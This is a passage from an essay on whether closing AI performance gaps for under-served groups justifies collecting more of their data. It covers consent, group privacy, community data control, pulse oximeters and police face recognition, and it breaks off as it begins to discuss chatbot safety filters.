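| Model's accuracy on the group | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 people | 140 people | 380 people |
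| 80% | 60 people | 250 people | 680 people |
| 50% | 95 people | 380 people | 1,070 people |

These figures assume a random sample, which volunteers rarely are. They also count only people to whom the question applies. To find out how often a model detects a disease, the developer needs 140 people who have it, so if one group member in ten has it, the developer must examine about 1,400. The sample must also be large enough to include rare forms of the disease. A 95% chance of including at least one patient with the blistering form requires 59 patients if 5% of them have it, and 299 if only 1% do.

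Even so, testing can require far fewer people than training. In the earlier scaling-law example, a developer needed training records from 6,400 members of a group of 10,000, or 64%. If the model is right 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within 3 percentage points would require records from about 4% of the group.

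## Does consent resolve the problem?

Even a developer who trains on synthetic faces needs some real people for testing, and can ask for their consent. If they give it, premise 5 of the dilemma, that the added exposure is itself a wrong, looks doubtful, since people often give up some privacy for things they want. But only valid consent has this effect. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace the usual conditions to medical ethics after the Second World War and to the GDPR. People must know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, agree to particular uses, and be able to change their minds later.

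### Five dollars for a face

In 2019 Google wanted face recognition on its Pixel 4 phone to work for people with darker skin, and used contractors from the recruitment firm Randstad to collect images of faces. According to Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces?* (2019), drawing on reporting by the New York Daily News, the workers offered Black people $5 gift cards for filling in a demographic survey and playing a "selfie game". While players did tasks such as following a dot on a phone's screen, the phone captured images of their faces to train a recognition algorithm. The workers approached homeless people, students and people attending the BET Awards, many of whom later said they had not known what the phone was doing.

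Google said it wanted the phone to recognise a wide range of faces without favouring one skin colour. International Business Times' *Google Pixel 4 face recognition research suspended due to exploitation concerns* reports that Google suspended the work and opened an investigation after the story became public. The City of Atlanta also demanded an explanation. In a statement that the television station WTSP published in full, Google concluded that the conduct had violated its training, scripts and policies on voluntary studies. Google did not say which of the reported acts it had confirmed, so the claim that workers deliberately sought out homeless people still rests on the newspaper's reporting.

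Google promised to do such research only at its own sites in future. That makes the workers easier to supervise, but makes it harder to recruit people who live far from a Google office or would feel out of place in one. In the statement, Google made no promise about the scans already collected.

Paying more than $5, the amount that made headlines, would not have made the consent valid. People who think they are playing a game have not agreed to a face scan, whatever they are paid, and they can't withdraw from a scan they don't know about. A larger payment might also add pressure, because someone who cannot afford a meal might find $500 harder to refuse than $5.

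### Sony's attempt to do it properly

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more careful attempt. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Sony AI released it in November 2025 so developers could test image models for bias. The median payment to the people in the photographs was 12 times the local minimum wage.

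Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, list what people had to be told before they took part, including the pay, that Sony would publish their pictures, and the risk that strangers would use the pictures for deepfakes or false online identities. Participants had to pass a short English test because all the documents were in English. Sony also told the recruiting firms not to reward people for bringing in others or guide anyone through signing up, to avoid pressuring or rushing participants.

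Some of these safeguards kept people out. The English test excluded anyone who could not read the form. Sony collected no photographs of children, so a developer can't use FHIBE to find out whether a model fails on them. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but people sued IBM over its Flickr faces under Illinois's biometric law, and the other three states have their own privacy laws.

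Participants supplied most of the labels themselves. They gave their ancestry instead of their race, and their pronouns instead of their gender identity or sex, because people more often make their pronouns public. One passage of the datasheet lists gender identity and sex, which contradicts the paper and the datasheet's table of labels. Participants could also report a disability or pregnancy, but Sony publishes only totals for these. The terms of use forbid training models on the photographs, except for tools that detect or reduce bias, and Xiang says the terms rule out race and gender classifiers.

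The labels also cover hair, pose, lighting and much else, which allowed Xiang and colleagues to look for the causes of some performance gaps:

| Task | Who got worse results | Main cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a face (one of the models tested) | People using he/him | No visible hair, often because of baldness |
| Marking out the parts of a face | Older people | Grey or white facial hair |
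| Checking whether two photographs show the same person | People using she/her | More varied hairstyles |

The last row is relevant to premise 3. A developer who knew only that the model was less accurate for women might collect more women's faces. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model more robust to changes of hairstyle, which would avoid adding to the attention that some groups already get.

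They also tested two general-purpose models. CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, assigned people using he/him a gender-neutral label with probability 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people using she/her. When the researchers asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, what crimes the person in a picture had committed, it gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry.

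FHIBE is less useful for the smallest groups. Its subjects fall into 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has nine photographs, some of which may show the same person. The terms also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools, including the kind of system that led to Nijeer Parks's arrest.

### Could consent supply training data?

A good test set does not show that developers can get training data in the same way. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and kept 10,318, or about $30 for each one it could use. It spent roughly another $450,000 on checks, legal services and a data platform. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers also worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

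Replacing the 4 million photographs that trained the Vec2Face+ generator would cost about $120 million at $30 each. This estimate is probably too high, because training photographs would not need such detailed labels and later projects can copy Sony's methods. A large technology company could afford such a collection, but a university laboratory could not. Xiang and colleagues say that how to collect training-scale datasets ethically still needs more research.

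Speech gives more reason for optimism. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) audited the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Most of those with more than 1,000 hours of recordings were scraped from the web, and the documentation of scraped datasets hardly ever mentioned consent. But Common Voice has collected more than 30,000 hours from volunteers, so consent can evidently work on a large scale when taking part is easy and many people like the purpose. It is less clear whether consent can produce enough recordings of one small group, which has fewer potential volunteers.

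Paying for photographs also creates an incentive to fake consent. Sony rejected 5,855 photographs, a fifth of all it had bought, because of faults in the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the people who sent them were not the people in them. Its checkers then searched for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 online, or 3.5%. At that rate, they would have found about 57 of the other 1,617. Some of these people may have submitted pictures that they had also posted themselves, but others may have had their pictures submitted to FHIBE without their knowledge.

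Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay contributed to the submission of strangers' photographs with forged consent. The recruiting firms offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which made such forgery more profitable. The incentive to forge consent is therefore stronger for scarcer groups. Checking for forgery also meant running participants' photographs through image searches, so protecting consent required some extra scrutiny of the people it was meant to protect.

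### Freedom to refuse

Anyone who turned down FHIBE lost only the fee, but members of a badly served group may have more to lose. Suppose a benefits office uses a face check that often fails on darker-skinned claimants, and asks them for photographs to improve it. They can refuse, but then they go on waiting for video calls, as people did in Florida. Lighter-skinned claimants get a working check without giving anything extra. The darker-skinned claimants' consent may be sincere, but the office is asking them for photographs in return for a service it already owes them. It could make the choice much freer by first opening a staffed desk that is as quick as a working face check.

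Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar imbalance in medicine, where a company might train a model on the records of public hospitals in poorer areas and sell it to private hospitals with richer patients. The poorer patients would take the privacy risk while the richer ones got the better care. Consent forms would not change that, but a promise to supply the public hospitals with the finished model might.

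Employment can also limit people's freedom to refuse. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) filmed about ten employees of the researchers' own institution working beside a robot, to train robots to be safe around humans. The employees had a written guarantee that refusing would not affect their jobs, and they could complain to a reviewer outside their chain of command. These protections are sensible, but the institution had recruited the employees as data-collection staff, and it isn't obvious what work would have been left for someone who refused to be filmed.

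### Agreeing to what, exactly?

Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that consent to AI training can ever be specific enough. They imagine an actor who records their voice for a system that narrates audiobooks. The same system could make that voice deliver hate speech or endorse a politician, and no consent form could list everything the voice might be made to say.

This objection is convincing for models that generate voices or faces, but less so for a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text and does not imitate the people whose recordings it was trained on. It is weaker still for a test set, because the developer can say in advance what the test will measure. Consent is therefore a stronger justification for collecting data to find a performance gap than for collecting data to train a general-purpose model to close it.

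Developers often don't ask for specific consent even when they could. Three of the largest speech datasets in Hutiri and colleagues' audit come from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read books aloud. Those readers agreed to make free audiobooks, which is different from agreeing to help train speech recognisers, though some would probably have been glad to do that as well.

### Changing one's mind

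People in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then publishes a new version without their pictures and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Sony relies on them to do so, since it does not track how they use the files. Participants also had to accept that withdrawal would not affect any software that others had already developed with their data.

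HABIT has an open licence, so anyone may copy and share it. Song and colleagues promise to remove a person's recordings from the copies they control within 14 working days, but they warn that copies already downloaded "cannot be recalled." They partly made up for this by releasing less than the consent form allowed and blurring everybody's face. When they retrained a robot on the blurred recordings, its success on each of six tasks changed by at most one trial in 20. People have less need to withdraw a recording that never showed their face, but blurring doesn't help when the system being corrected is a face recogniser.

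Pistilli and Trevelin mention machine unlearning as a partial remedy when a model has already learned from a withdrawn record. In one version, a developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. When someone withdraws, only the small model trained on their record needs retraining. But if a group contributed only 40 records, each small model learns from about two of them. Making withdrawal easier in this way could therefore make the combined model worse for the groups with the fewest records.

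For *HUI360*, Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues (2026) placed a robot with an all-round camera in nine locations and recorded passers-by over three months, to learn to predict who would approach it. They told the building's employees by email and everyone else by posters, and people who objected could ask for removal. Notice with a right to opt out is weaker than asking people first. Handling the opt-outs also involved more surveillance, because the researchers ran face recognition on the recordings to find the people who had objected, then checked the results by hand.

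So to be removed from the dataset, the people who least wanted a machine to examine their faces had to let one do so, and the software presumably had to examine other people's faces to find theirs. The software could also miss people from some groups more often than others. If a hypothetical person appears in ten clips and the software finds each appearance 98% of the time, it has about an 82% chance of finding all ten. If the person belongs to a group it recognises only 85% of the time, the chance is about 20%. A reviewer who checks only the matches will catch false matches but not missed appearances. The people whom face recognition recognises least reliably would be the most likely to stay in the dataset against their will.

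Withdrawal can also shift a burden from one member of a small group to another. Sony promises to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible to preserve the dataset's diversity, so when one of the few people with a rare combination of traits leaves, Sony has to look for another.

### What volunteers reveal about everyone else

Even if everyone in a dataset has given perfect consent, their data can still expose people who refused. Those people's interest in what others can infer about them is part of group privacy.

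Imagine an app with 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are gay. The developer wants to know whether the app works badly for them and asks for volunteers. Two hundred gay users and 800 others state their sexual orientation and allow the developer to link it to their activity. The developer can now compare error rates, but it can also train a classifier to guess orientation from activity and run it on the 99,000 people who did not volunteer, including 1,800 who are gay.

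Suppose the classifier flags 80% of gay users and 2% of the others. It then flags 1,440 gay users and 1,944 others. If π is the group's share of the people checked, *s* the share of members it flags and *f* the share of non-members it flags, the probability that a flagged person is a member is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

A non-volunteer whom the classifier labels as gay has a 43% chance of being gay, compared with 1.8% for a random non-volunteer. In a country that prosecutes gay people, all 3,384 people labeled as gay would be in danger, including the 1,944 whom the classifier got wrong.

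The 1,800 refused, but that did not prevent this. One volunteer dropping out would barely have changed the result either, since the classifier would have learned much the same from the other 199. Differential privacy would not necessarily help, because it still preserves patterns across many people.

Such inferences can come from data that isn't obviously sensitive. Pistilli and Trevelin recount how the American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving advertisements for baby products, and later found out that she was pregnant.

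Saying that the volunteers wronged the others would go too far, because if every member could veto every disclosure, nobody could come out or talk publicly about an illness. The duty falls more naturally on the developer, who chose to hold labels next to activity logs. If the volunteers had split their answers between two parties, as in the hiring audits that He and colleagues describe, the developer could have measured the gap without holding labels to train a classifier on.

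FHIBE's ban on race and gender classifiers addresses the same risk, but only by contract. FHIBE probably adds little danger, because larger sets of labelled faces already exist and Sony withheld the labels for disability and pregnancy. The first labelled collection for a rare or hidden trait that no public dataset covers would add much more.

### When a community holds the data

If one person's data affects a whole group, perhaps the group should control it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance applied this idea to data about Indigenous peoples in its 2019 CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, the community has a say in how others use the data and should share in the benefits, so an individual's consent isn't enough.

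The best-known working example is Te Hiku Media, a tribal media company in the far north of New Zealand. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that the company built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from decades of radio archives and extra clips it requested. Cleary gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92% and cites Time magazine's judgement that it did better than similar attempts by large technology companies.

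According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, the archive holds about 1,000 hours of speech, all contributed with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership. Te Hiku licenses its tools under terms named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which forbid uses such as discrimination and surveillance. The archive is small compared with the largest scraped collections, but it was enough to build a useful recogniser of one language. It is therefore better evidence than FHIBE that people can supply training data on their own terms.

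The archive also shows what a guardian can add to individual consent. People who spoke on the radio 30 years ago can hardly have had machine learning in mind, and some have presumably died. Nobody can now get their specific agreement. An organisation that knows their families and answers to the same community can decide on a new use more credibly than a distant company could.

Building such an organisation takes money and time. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's Papa Reo project, a seven-year, government-funded programme meant to let smaller Indigenous language communities build their own speech tools while keeping control of their data. Without such support, community control may be available only to groups that already have a radio station and an archive.

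Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., worked with Google to record about 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may use them, and Google can use them to improve its own products. This gives the university far more control than the Pixel 4 players had over their scans. But a licence controls only the recordings. Howard's ownership does not by itself determine where people use Google's speech recogniser if it becomes better at understanding African American English.

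### Who speaks for the group?

Te Hiku has a fairly strong claim to act for at least part of its community. National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025) notes that its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the assembly of the Aupōuri tribe. This links decisions about the data to an existing political body. But a member of the tribe who objected to one of Te Hiku's licences might have to complain to the person who granted it. People from many other tribes also speak Māori, and they have no obvious say in that assembly.

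Most groups that models serve badly have no assembly that could consent on their behalf. Nobody elected Howard to represent everyone who speaks African American English, and no organisation can consent for all dark-skinned women or all people who stammer. A charity or professional association may know a group well and still speak mainly for its better-educated or more confident members. A developer can also choose the organisation most likely to agree. Publishing the terms and consulting several organisations would make that harder, but would not give any of them a mandate to speak for the whole group.

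Even a legitimate body has to deal with members who disagree. Suppose a language has 10,000 speakers, and a large company wants recordings to improve its dictation software. Six thousand oppose the deal because they fear that the authorities will use the same technology to monitor calls. The other 4,000 want software that understands them. If each speaker decides individually, the company can get enough recordings from the 4,000 to build a recogniser that works on everybody, including those who objected. If the majority decides, the 4,000 are left with bad software because of their neighbours' fears.

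The group's decision should probably bind the shared archive without completely overriding members who disagree. A speaker should be able to keep their own recordings out of a licensed dataset that the majority approves, or train a private copy on their own phone for better dictation if the majority refuses. A licence that allows dictation but forbids monitoring might satisfy many people on both sides. However, enforcing it depends on the community being able to find out about a breach and afford a lawyer, and a company's promise would not necessarily stop a government from demanding the software.

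## When is a group justified in refusing to be recognised better?

Speakers of a language can disagree over whether they want dictation software to understand them, and measurement won't settle the matter if they disagree about what others will do with the software. Measurement won't settle disagreements over the dilemma's two moral premises either. Premise 2 is that a performance gap is a wrong, and that the people responsible for the model should close the gap. Premise 5 is that the extra exposure needed to close it is also a wrong. Medical oximeters and police face recognition both fail Black people more often than white people, but the two cases support very different judgments of these premises.

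### Oximeters that report too much oxygen

A pulse oximeter estimates the blood's oxygen level by shining red and infrared light through a finger and measuring the light that comes out. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, and the device tends to read too high on darker skin, so a nurse who trusts the reading may withhold oxygen from someone who needs it. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared hospital patients' readings with samples of their arterial blood. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

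The error can also change a diagnosis. Sleep studies often count an interruption in breathing only if the sleeper's oxygen falls far enough. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, identified breathing events from airflow. Oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer of those events in Black participants than in white ones. For a patient with 18 events an hour, missing a fifth would reduce the count to about 14, below the usual cut-off of 15, and change the diagnosis from moderate to mild sleep apnoea. This is less direct evidence than a blood sample, because oxygen might also fall less for reasons unrelated to skin colour.

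The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues described in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommended, but did not require, testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Researchers later searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters*, only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A company may have run a test that its summary leaves out, so this is only a rough measure of how many followed the recommendation.

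The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a newer draft, but its recommendations are also non-binding. The FDA expected some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without significant changes, and said it would generally review their updated labels within 30 days. The draft is still not final, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for an oximeter processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

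Premise 2 is hard to deny here, because the patient needs an accurate reading and a manufacturer sold the hospital a device that is supposed to give one. Premise 5 is much weaker. Laboratories typically test an oximeter by asking healthy volunteers to breathe air with less oxygen while staff take blood samples. This is unpleasant and carries some risk, but volunteers can agree to it for pay, and nobody has to keep watching them afterwards.

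### Police searches that suggest the wrong person

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, they can search for the face among more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the search software. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's program, which police were using at the time.

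Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates, meaning how often a search for someone who is not in the database still suggests a match:

| People searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 1,000 such searches, the software would be expected to suggest a wrong match less than once for white people and about 99 times for Black women. The combined rate for Black people depends heavily on the share of women. It was 5.5% in the test, which implies that about half of the Black test subjects were women. If 85% of the Black people police searched for were men, the combined rate would be about 1.8%, still far above the white rate.

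According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply when the software runs at a lower threshold. The threshold is how similar two faces must be before the software suggests a match, so raising it removes wrong suggestions but also some correct ones. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Police could therefore have reduced the errors without collecting any more photographs of Black people. Newer software was also available, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

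The privacy regulator had not known about the problem. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm, intended for a new national matching service, on a dataset that the Metropolitan Police already had for studying demographic differences. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described a new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. The Home Office had earlier claimed only that the new algorithm had no statistically significant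 bias, which is a weaker claim because a test can miss a real difference if it includes few people from a group.

The same announcement promised mandatory independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology. But that month the police inspectorate found that the software already in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, adds that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

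### The case for refusal

The argument for refusing better recognition starts from the claim that police use this technology to control Black people. Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, made an influential version of it in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017). Hassein notes that Baltimore police had used face recognition to identify people in the uprising that followed Freddie Gray's death, and that half of American adults were in a police face recognition database. Hassein wants to abolish police and prisons, and considers it clear that no technology under police control will benefit Black people. Many readers will reject that premise, and Hassein supports it with examples of harm but does not weigh them against possible benefits.

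The argument's next premise is that greater accuracy makes such a system more effective against the group. Zoé Samudzi gives an example in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. South Africa's apartheid government photographed Black people for passbooks, the documents it used to control their movements. It used a Polaroid camera that could boost its flash by 42% to suit darker skin. Samudzi reports one photographer's belief that Polaroid designed the camera for this purpose, but also mentions that the company may have wanted customers who sold chocolate and dark furniture. Whatever Polaroid intended, the camera's better pictures of Black people helped the government control them.

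If both premises are true, being included is no benefit, and the group has good reason to refuse. In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) explains why companies and researchers may still treat inclusion as an obvious good. A company that promises a more diverse dataset admits that its product did harm, but presents a better version as the solution. Hoffmann says this normalises a "near total absence of the word 'no'" in discussions of data ethics. The company gets good publicity and more detailed data, and may avoid regulation, while the group gets recognition only on the company's terms.

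Hoffmann's examples are deliberately selective, so they can't show how often promises of inclusion have prevented a ban. Hoffmann notes in a footnote that IBM gave up face recognition while the article was being revised, and that Amazon and Microsoft then said they would stop selling it to police. Public criticism of biased systems can evidently lead companies to withdraw them as well as to build larger datasets.

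The sociologist Ruha Benjamin uses two meanings of "exposure" to connect the harm of being overlooked with the harm of being watched. A camera's exposure can make a face visible, while exposure to surveillance makes a person vulnerable. *Race after Technology* (Benjamin, 2019) also retells a television comedy in which a company's new sensors do not detect its Black employees. The company hires white workers to trigger the sensors for them, then has to hire equal numbers of Black workers to avoid discriminating, and so on until it reinstalls the old sensors, which would have been much simpler to do at the start.

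### What makes inclusion predatory?

The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor uses the term predatory inclusion for programmes that claim to include a marginalised group but do it more harm than good. Taylor's main case is American housing, where lenders that had long excluded Black buyers began to offer them loans on exploitative terms. The AI Now Institute applies the idea to face data and questions whether researchers should collect more of it from people already heavily surveilled, when the resulting tools could be used to surveil them further. Weinberg (2022) reviews 58 sources in *Rethinking Fairness* and lists predatory inclusion among nine main criticisms of technical approaches to fairness.

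Whether inclusion does more harm than good depends on the alternative. A family with an overpriced mortgage may be better off than with no mortgage and still be exploited, because the lender could have offered fair terms. Similarly, an accurate police system might be better for Black people than an inaccurate one that police use anyway, but worse than no system at all. Hassein and Samudzi compare the accurate system with no system, while people who want the errors fixed usually compare it with the one already in use.

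Paying volunteers to test an oximeter doesn't look predatory on either comparison, as long as the pay is fair, the manufacturer acts on the results, and the volunteers' hospitals can afford the improved device.

### Police use the system anyway

Samudzi doubts that more accurate recognition would help much in a country where police regularly arrest Black people for "fitting the description". Samudzi acknowledges the most common reply, that better recognition would mean fewer wrongful arrests, and reports that 98.1% of the matches in the London police's early trials were wrong and that Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots.

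That may be right about American policing, but it is little comfort to someone like Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail after a false match. Hassein hopes that being hard to recognise will give Black people some temporary protection from the state. A missed match can provide that, because the police fail to find someone they are looking for, but a false match draws their attention to someone who had nothing to do with the case.

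Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women, of whom 700 are in the database and 300 are not. In this example, only the 9.9% false positive rate behind the first row comes from the British test.

| System | Correct matches | False matches for women not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Current software, low threshold | 630 | 30 |
| Current software, high threshold | 490 | 1 |
| Better software | 686 | 1 |
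| No software | 0 | 0 |

Both sides have reason to prefer the high threshold to the low one, because it protects innocent women and limits what the police can do. They disagree about the better software, which finds 196 more people than the high threshold does. If those people are violent offenders, other Black women may be safer. If they are demonstrators, as in Baltimore, the group may be worse off. The reply is therefore a strong argument against keeping the current system. But it doesn't show that the group must help build a better one, since police could avoid most of the false matches by raising the threshold, or all of them by stopping the searches.

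Equal accuracy would not equalise the risk of a false match either if police scan some groups more often. South Wales Police officers sometimes photograph people with a phone and compare their faces with custody photographs. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that people from ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested, but 24% of the 271 people scanned this way in 2025. Officers were therefore about four times as likely to scan a resident from an ethnic minority as a white resident. Even if the software had the same error rate for everyone, the ethnic minority resident would face roughly four times the risk of a false match.

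Police choices also determine the total number of false matches. Computer Weekly reports that one program for scanning passers-by against a watchlist, at its recommended setting, falsely matches about one person in 6,000 when the list has 10,000 faces, but one in 60,000 when it has 1,000. At lower thresholds for declaring a match, false matches became significantly more common for Black people than for white or Asian people. Police can reduce false matches by using a shorter list and a higher threshold.

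### Refusal affects other members too

If most members of a group refuse to contribute photographs, phone face locks may remain unreliable for members who want to use them. This may do little to stop the police, who already have 19 million custody photographs that nobody volunteered. Withholding data is therefore a better way to resist a company that depends on volunteers than a government that can take what it needs. A ban on police use of such unreliable technology, which Hassein also proposes, would deal with the problem more directly.

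Refusal can lead to more targeted collection. The Partnership on AI notes that when heavily watched groups withhold their data, they become scarcer in datasets, and well-meaning developers make a special effort to collect more from them. It recommends starting from what the group needs, which might include asking whether its members want the system at all.

### Would withdrawal make everyone worse off?

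Making a system equally useless for everybody would close its performance gap. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "levelling-down objection" for the complaint that, if equality is good in itself, harming the better-off is good in one respect even when it helps nobody.

Suppose a hospital has 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients with dangerously low oxygen. With oximeters, staff identify 95 of the light-skinned patients and 85 of the dark-skinned patients. Without oximeters, they identify 60 in each group. Removing the oximeters would close the 10-point gap, but staff would miss another 60 patients, 25 of them dark-skinned. Premise 2 can't plausibly require this. The hospital should keep its oximeters and take a blood sample when a reading seems doubtful, while the manufacturer improves the device.

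Stricter rules could accidentally level down. Lipnick and colleagues welcome the FDA's draft but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines it. For instance, if the required tests made the cheapest oximeters unaffordable for clinics in poor countries, some patients there would have no oximeter.

The objection is weaker against withdrawing police face recognition, because withdrawal would benefit people whom police would otherwise have wrongly suspected. It could also make others worse off. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. A before-and-after comparison in one area cannot show that the cameras caused the fall, but at least some of the arrests probably would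 not have happened without them. An argument about equality alone won't resolve this conflict between different people's interests.

### Changing one feature at a time

Hassein's argument is about police, but Hassein says people have also applied it to many other fields. Four questions help show how far it extends.

| Question | Oximeter | Face lock on a phone | Police database search |
|---|---|---|---|
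| Who benefits when it works? | The patient | The owner | Victims and the public, but rarely the person police identify |
| Can people opt out? | Usually, though a very ill patient may have little choice | Yes, by using a passcode | No |
| Can the data be confined to its purpose? | Fairly easily for a laboratory test | Only if the developer prevents reuse of the training photographs | With difficulty; inspectors found custody images that forces should have deleted |
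| Would it be acceptable if it worked equally well for everyone? | Yes | For most people | People disagree |

Whether a refusal is justified can depend on a single fact about how the system is used. If an oximeter sent its readings to an insurer that charged sick people more, a group might reasonably prefer the device to be inaccurate for its members. If a police system could identify only lost children and unconscious people, and courts could enforce that limit, refusing to help improve it would be much harder to justify.

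Data is hard to confine to one purpose, even when the original purpose is harmless. Hoffmann points out that census data helped American officials intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and that population records in several European countries helped the Nazis find Jewish and Romani people. Someone filling in a census form years earlier could hardly have predicted such uses.

The last question in the table matters most. If a system would be wrong even with equal error rates, the people responsible should stop using it, and the group has no duty to help them improve it. If the system would be acceptable, the group has a claim to a version that works, and the dispute is about the terms on which its members contribute. When people disagree about whether a use is acceptable, as they do about police searches, those who cannot opt out have an especially strong claim to a say in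 whether police use the system. That claim does not give some members a right to keep a useful product inaccurate for the rest.

### Who should bear the cost of repair?

Fixing a system's failures on a group costs money, which the developer can pay, but it may also require people in that group to accept discomfort or exposure. For example, a developer can't test an oximeter on dark skin without dark-skinned volunteers.

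Suppose the tests for a new oximeter cost $400,000 and the manufacturer sells two million devices. If it passes the cost on to all buyers, each device costs 20 cents more. If it instead sells a separate, more expensive device for dark skin, dark-skinned patients pay for the improvement. They also bear the burden if a hospital keeps the old oximeters and takes extra arterial blood samples, which can be painful, only from them.

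The manufacturer should pay first, because it chose how to test the device, profits from the sales and could have found the error before patients did. Spreading the cost across all users is also reasonable, since each would pay very little and lighter-skinned users have long had a device that worked well for them. The manufacturer already sold the device as a way to measure the group's oxygen, so charging its members for the repair would make them pay extra for what other patients get at the normal price. That weakens the best argument for charging them, which is that only they benefit from the repair.

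Paying volunteers can make the tests fairer to them if they know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Patients harmed by the oximeter should also be compensated, but that is a poor substitute for fixing the device. If ten patients a year won $20,000 each, the manufacturer would pay $200,000 annually, half the cost of the tests, and might be tempted to postpone them. Most injured patients would never make a claim, because they would not know that the oximeter had given a false reading.

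For police searches, the government should pay for better software and independent tests, since it chose the system and decides how police use it. Whether it should also ask Black people for more photographs depends on whether the public, including the people most affected, accepts that police should have the system at all. Until then, police could suspend the searches or restrict them to serious crimes with a high threshold. Suspension harms victims whose cases police then fail to solve, but continuing at a low threshold harms innocent people, disproportionately Black women.

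## Do safety filters that fail some groups need more of those groups' conversations?

A chatbot's safety filter is a classifier or trained refusal that blocks or flags harmful requests and outputs. It can fail a group by missing harmful requests in the group's language or by flagging its members' innocent conversations. The company can't suspend the filter as easily as police can suspend a face search that suggests too many wrong people, because harmful requests would then get through. If correcting the failures takes more of the group's conversations, the company must choose between leaving them uncorrected and surveilling the group more, and conversations reveal more about people than their faces do.

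### From a flagged chat to a retrained filter

Filters learn partly from what people type into the product. The process typically goes like this:

1. A classifier scores each conversation and flags those that look harmful.
2. The company keeps the flagged conversations for longer than the others.
3. A human reviewer or another model judges whether each flag was right.
4. The company uses these judgements as labels to train the next version of the filter.

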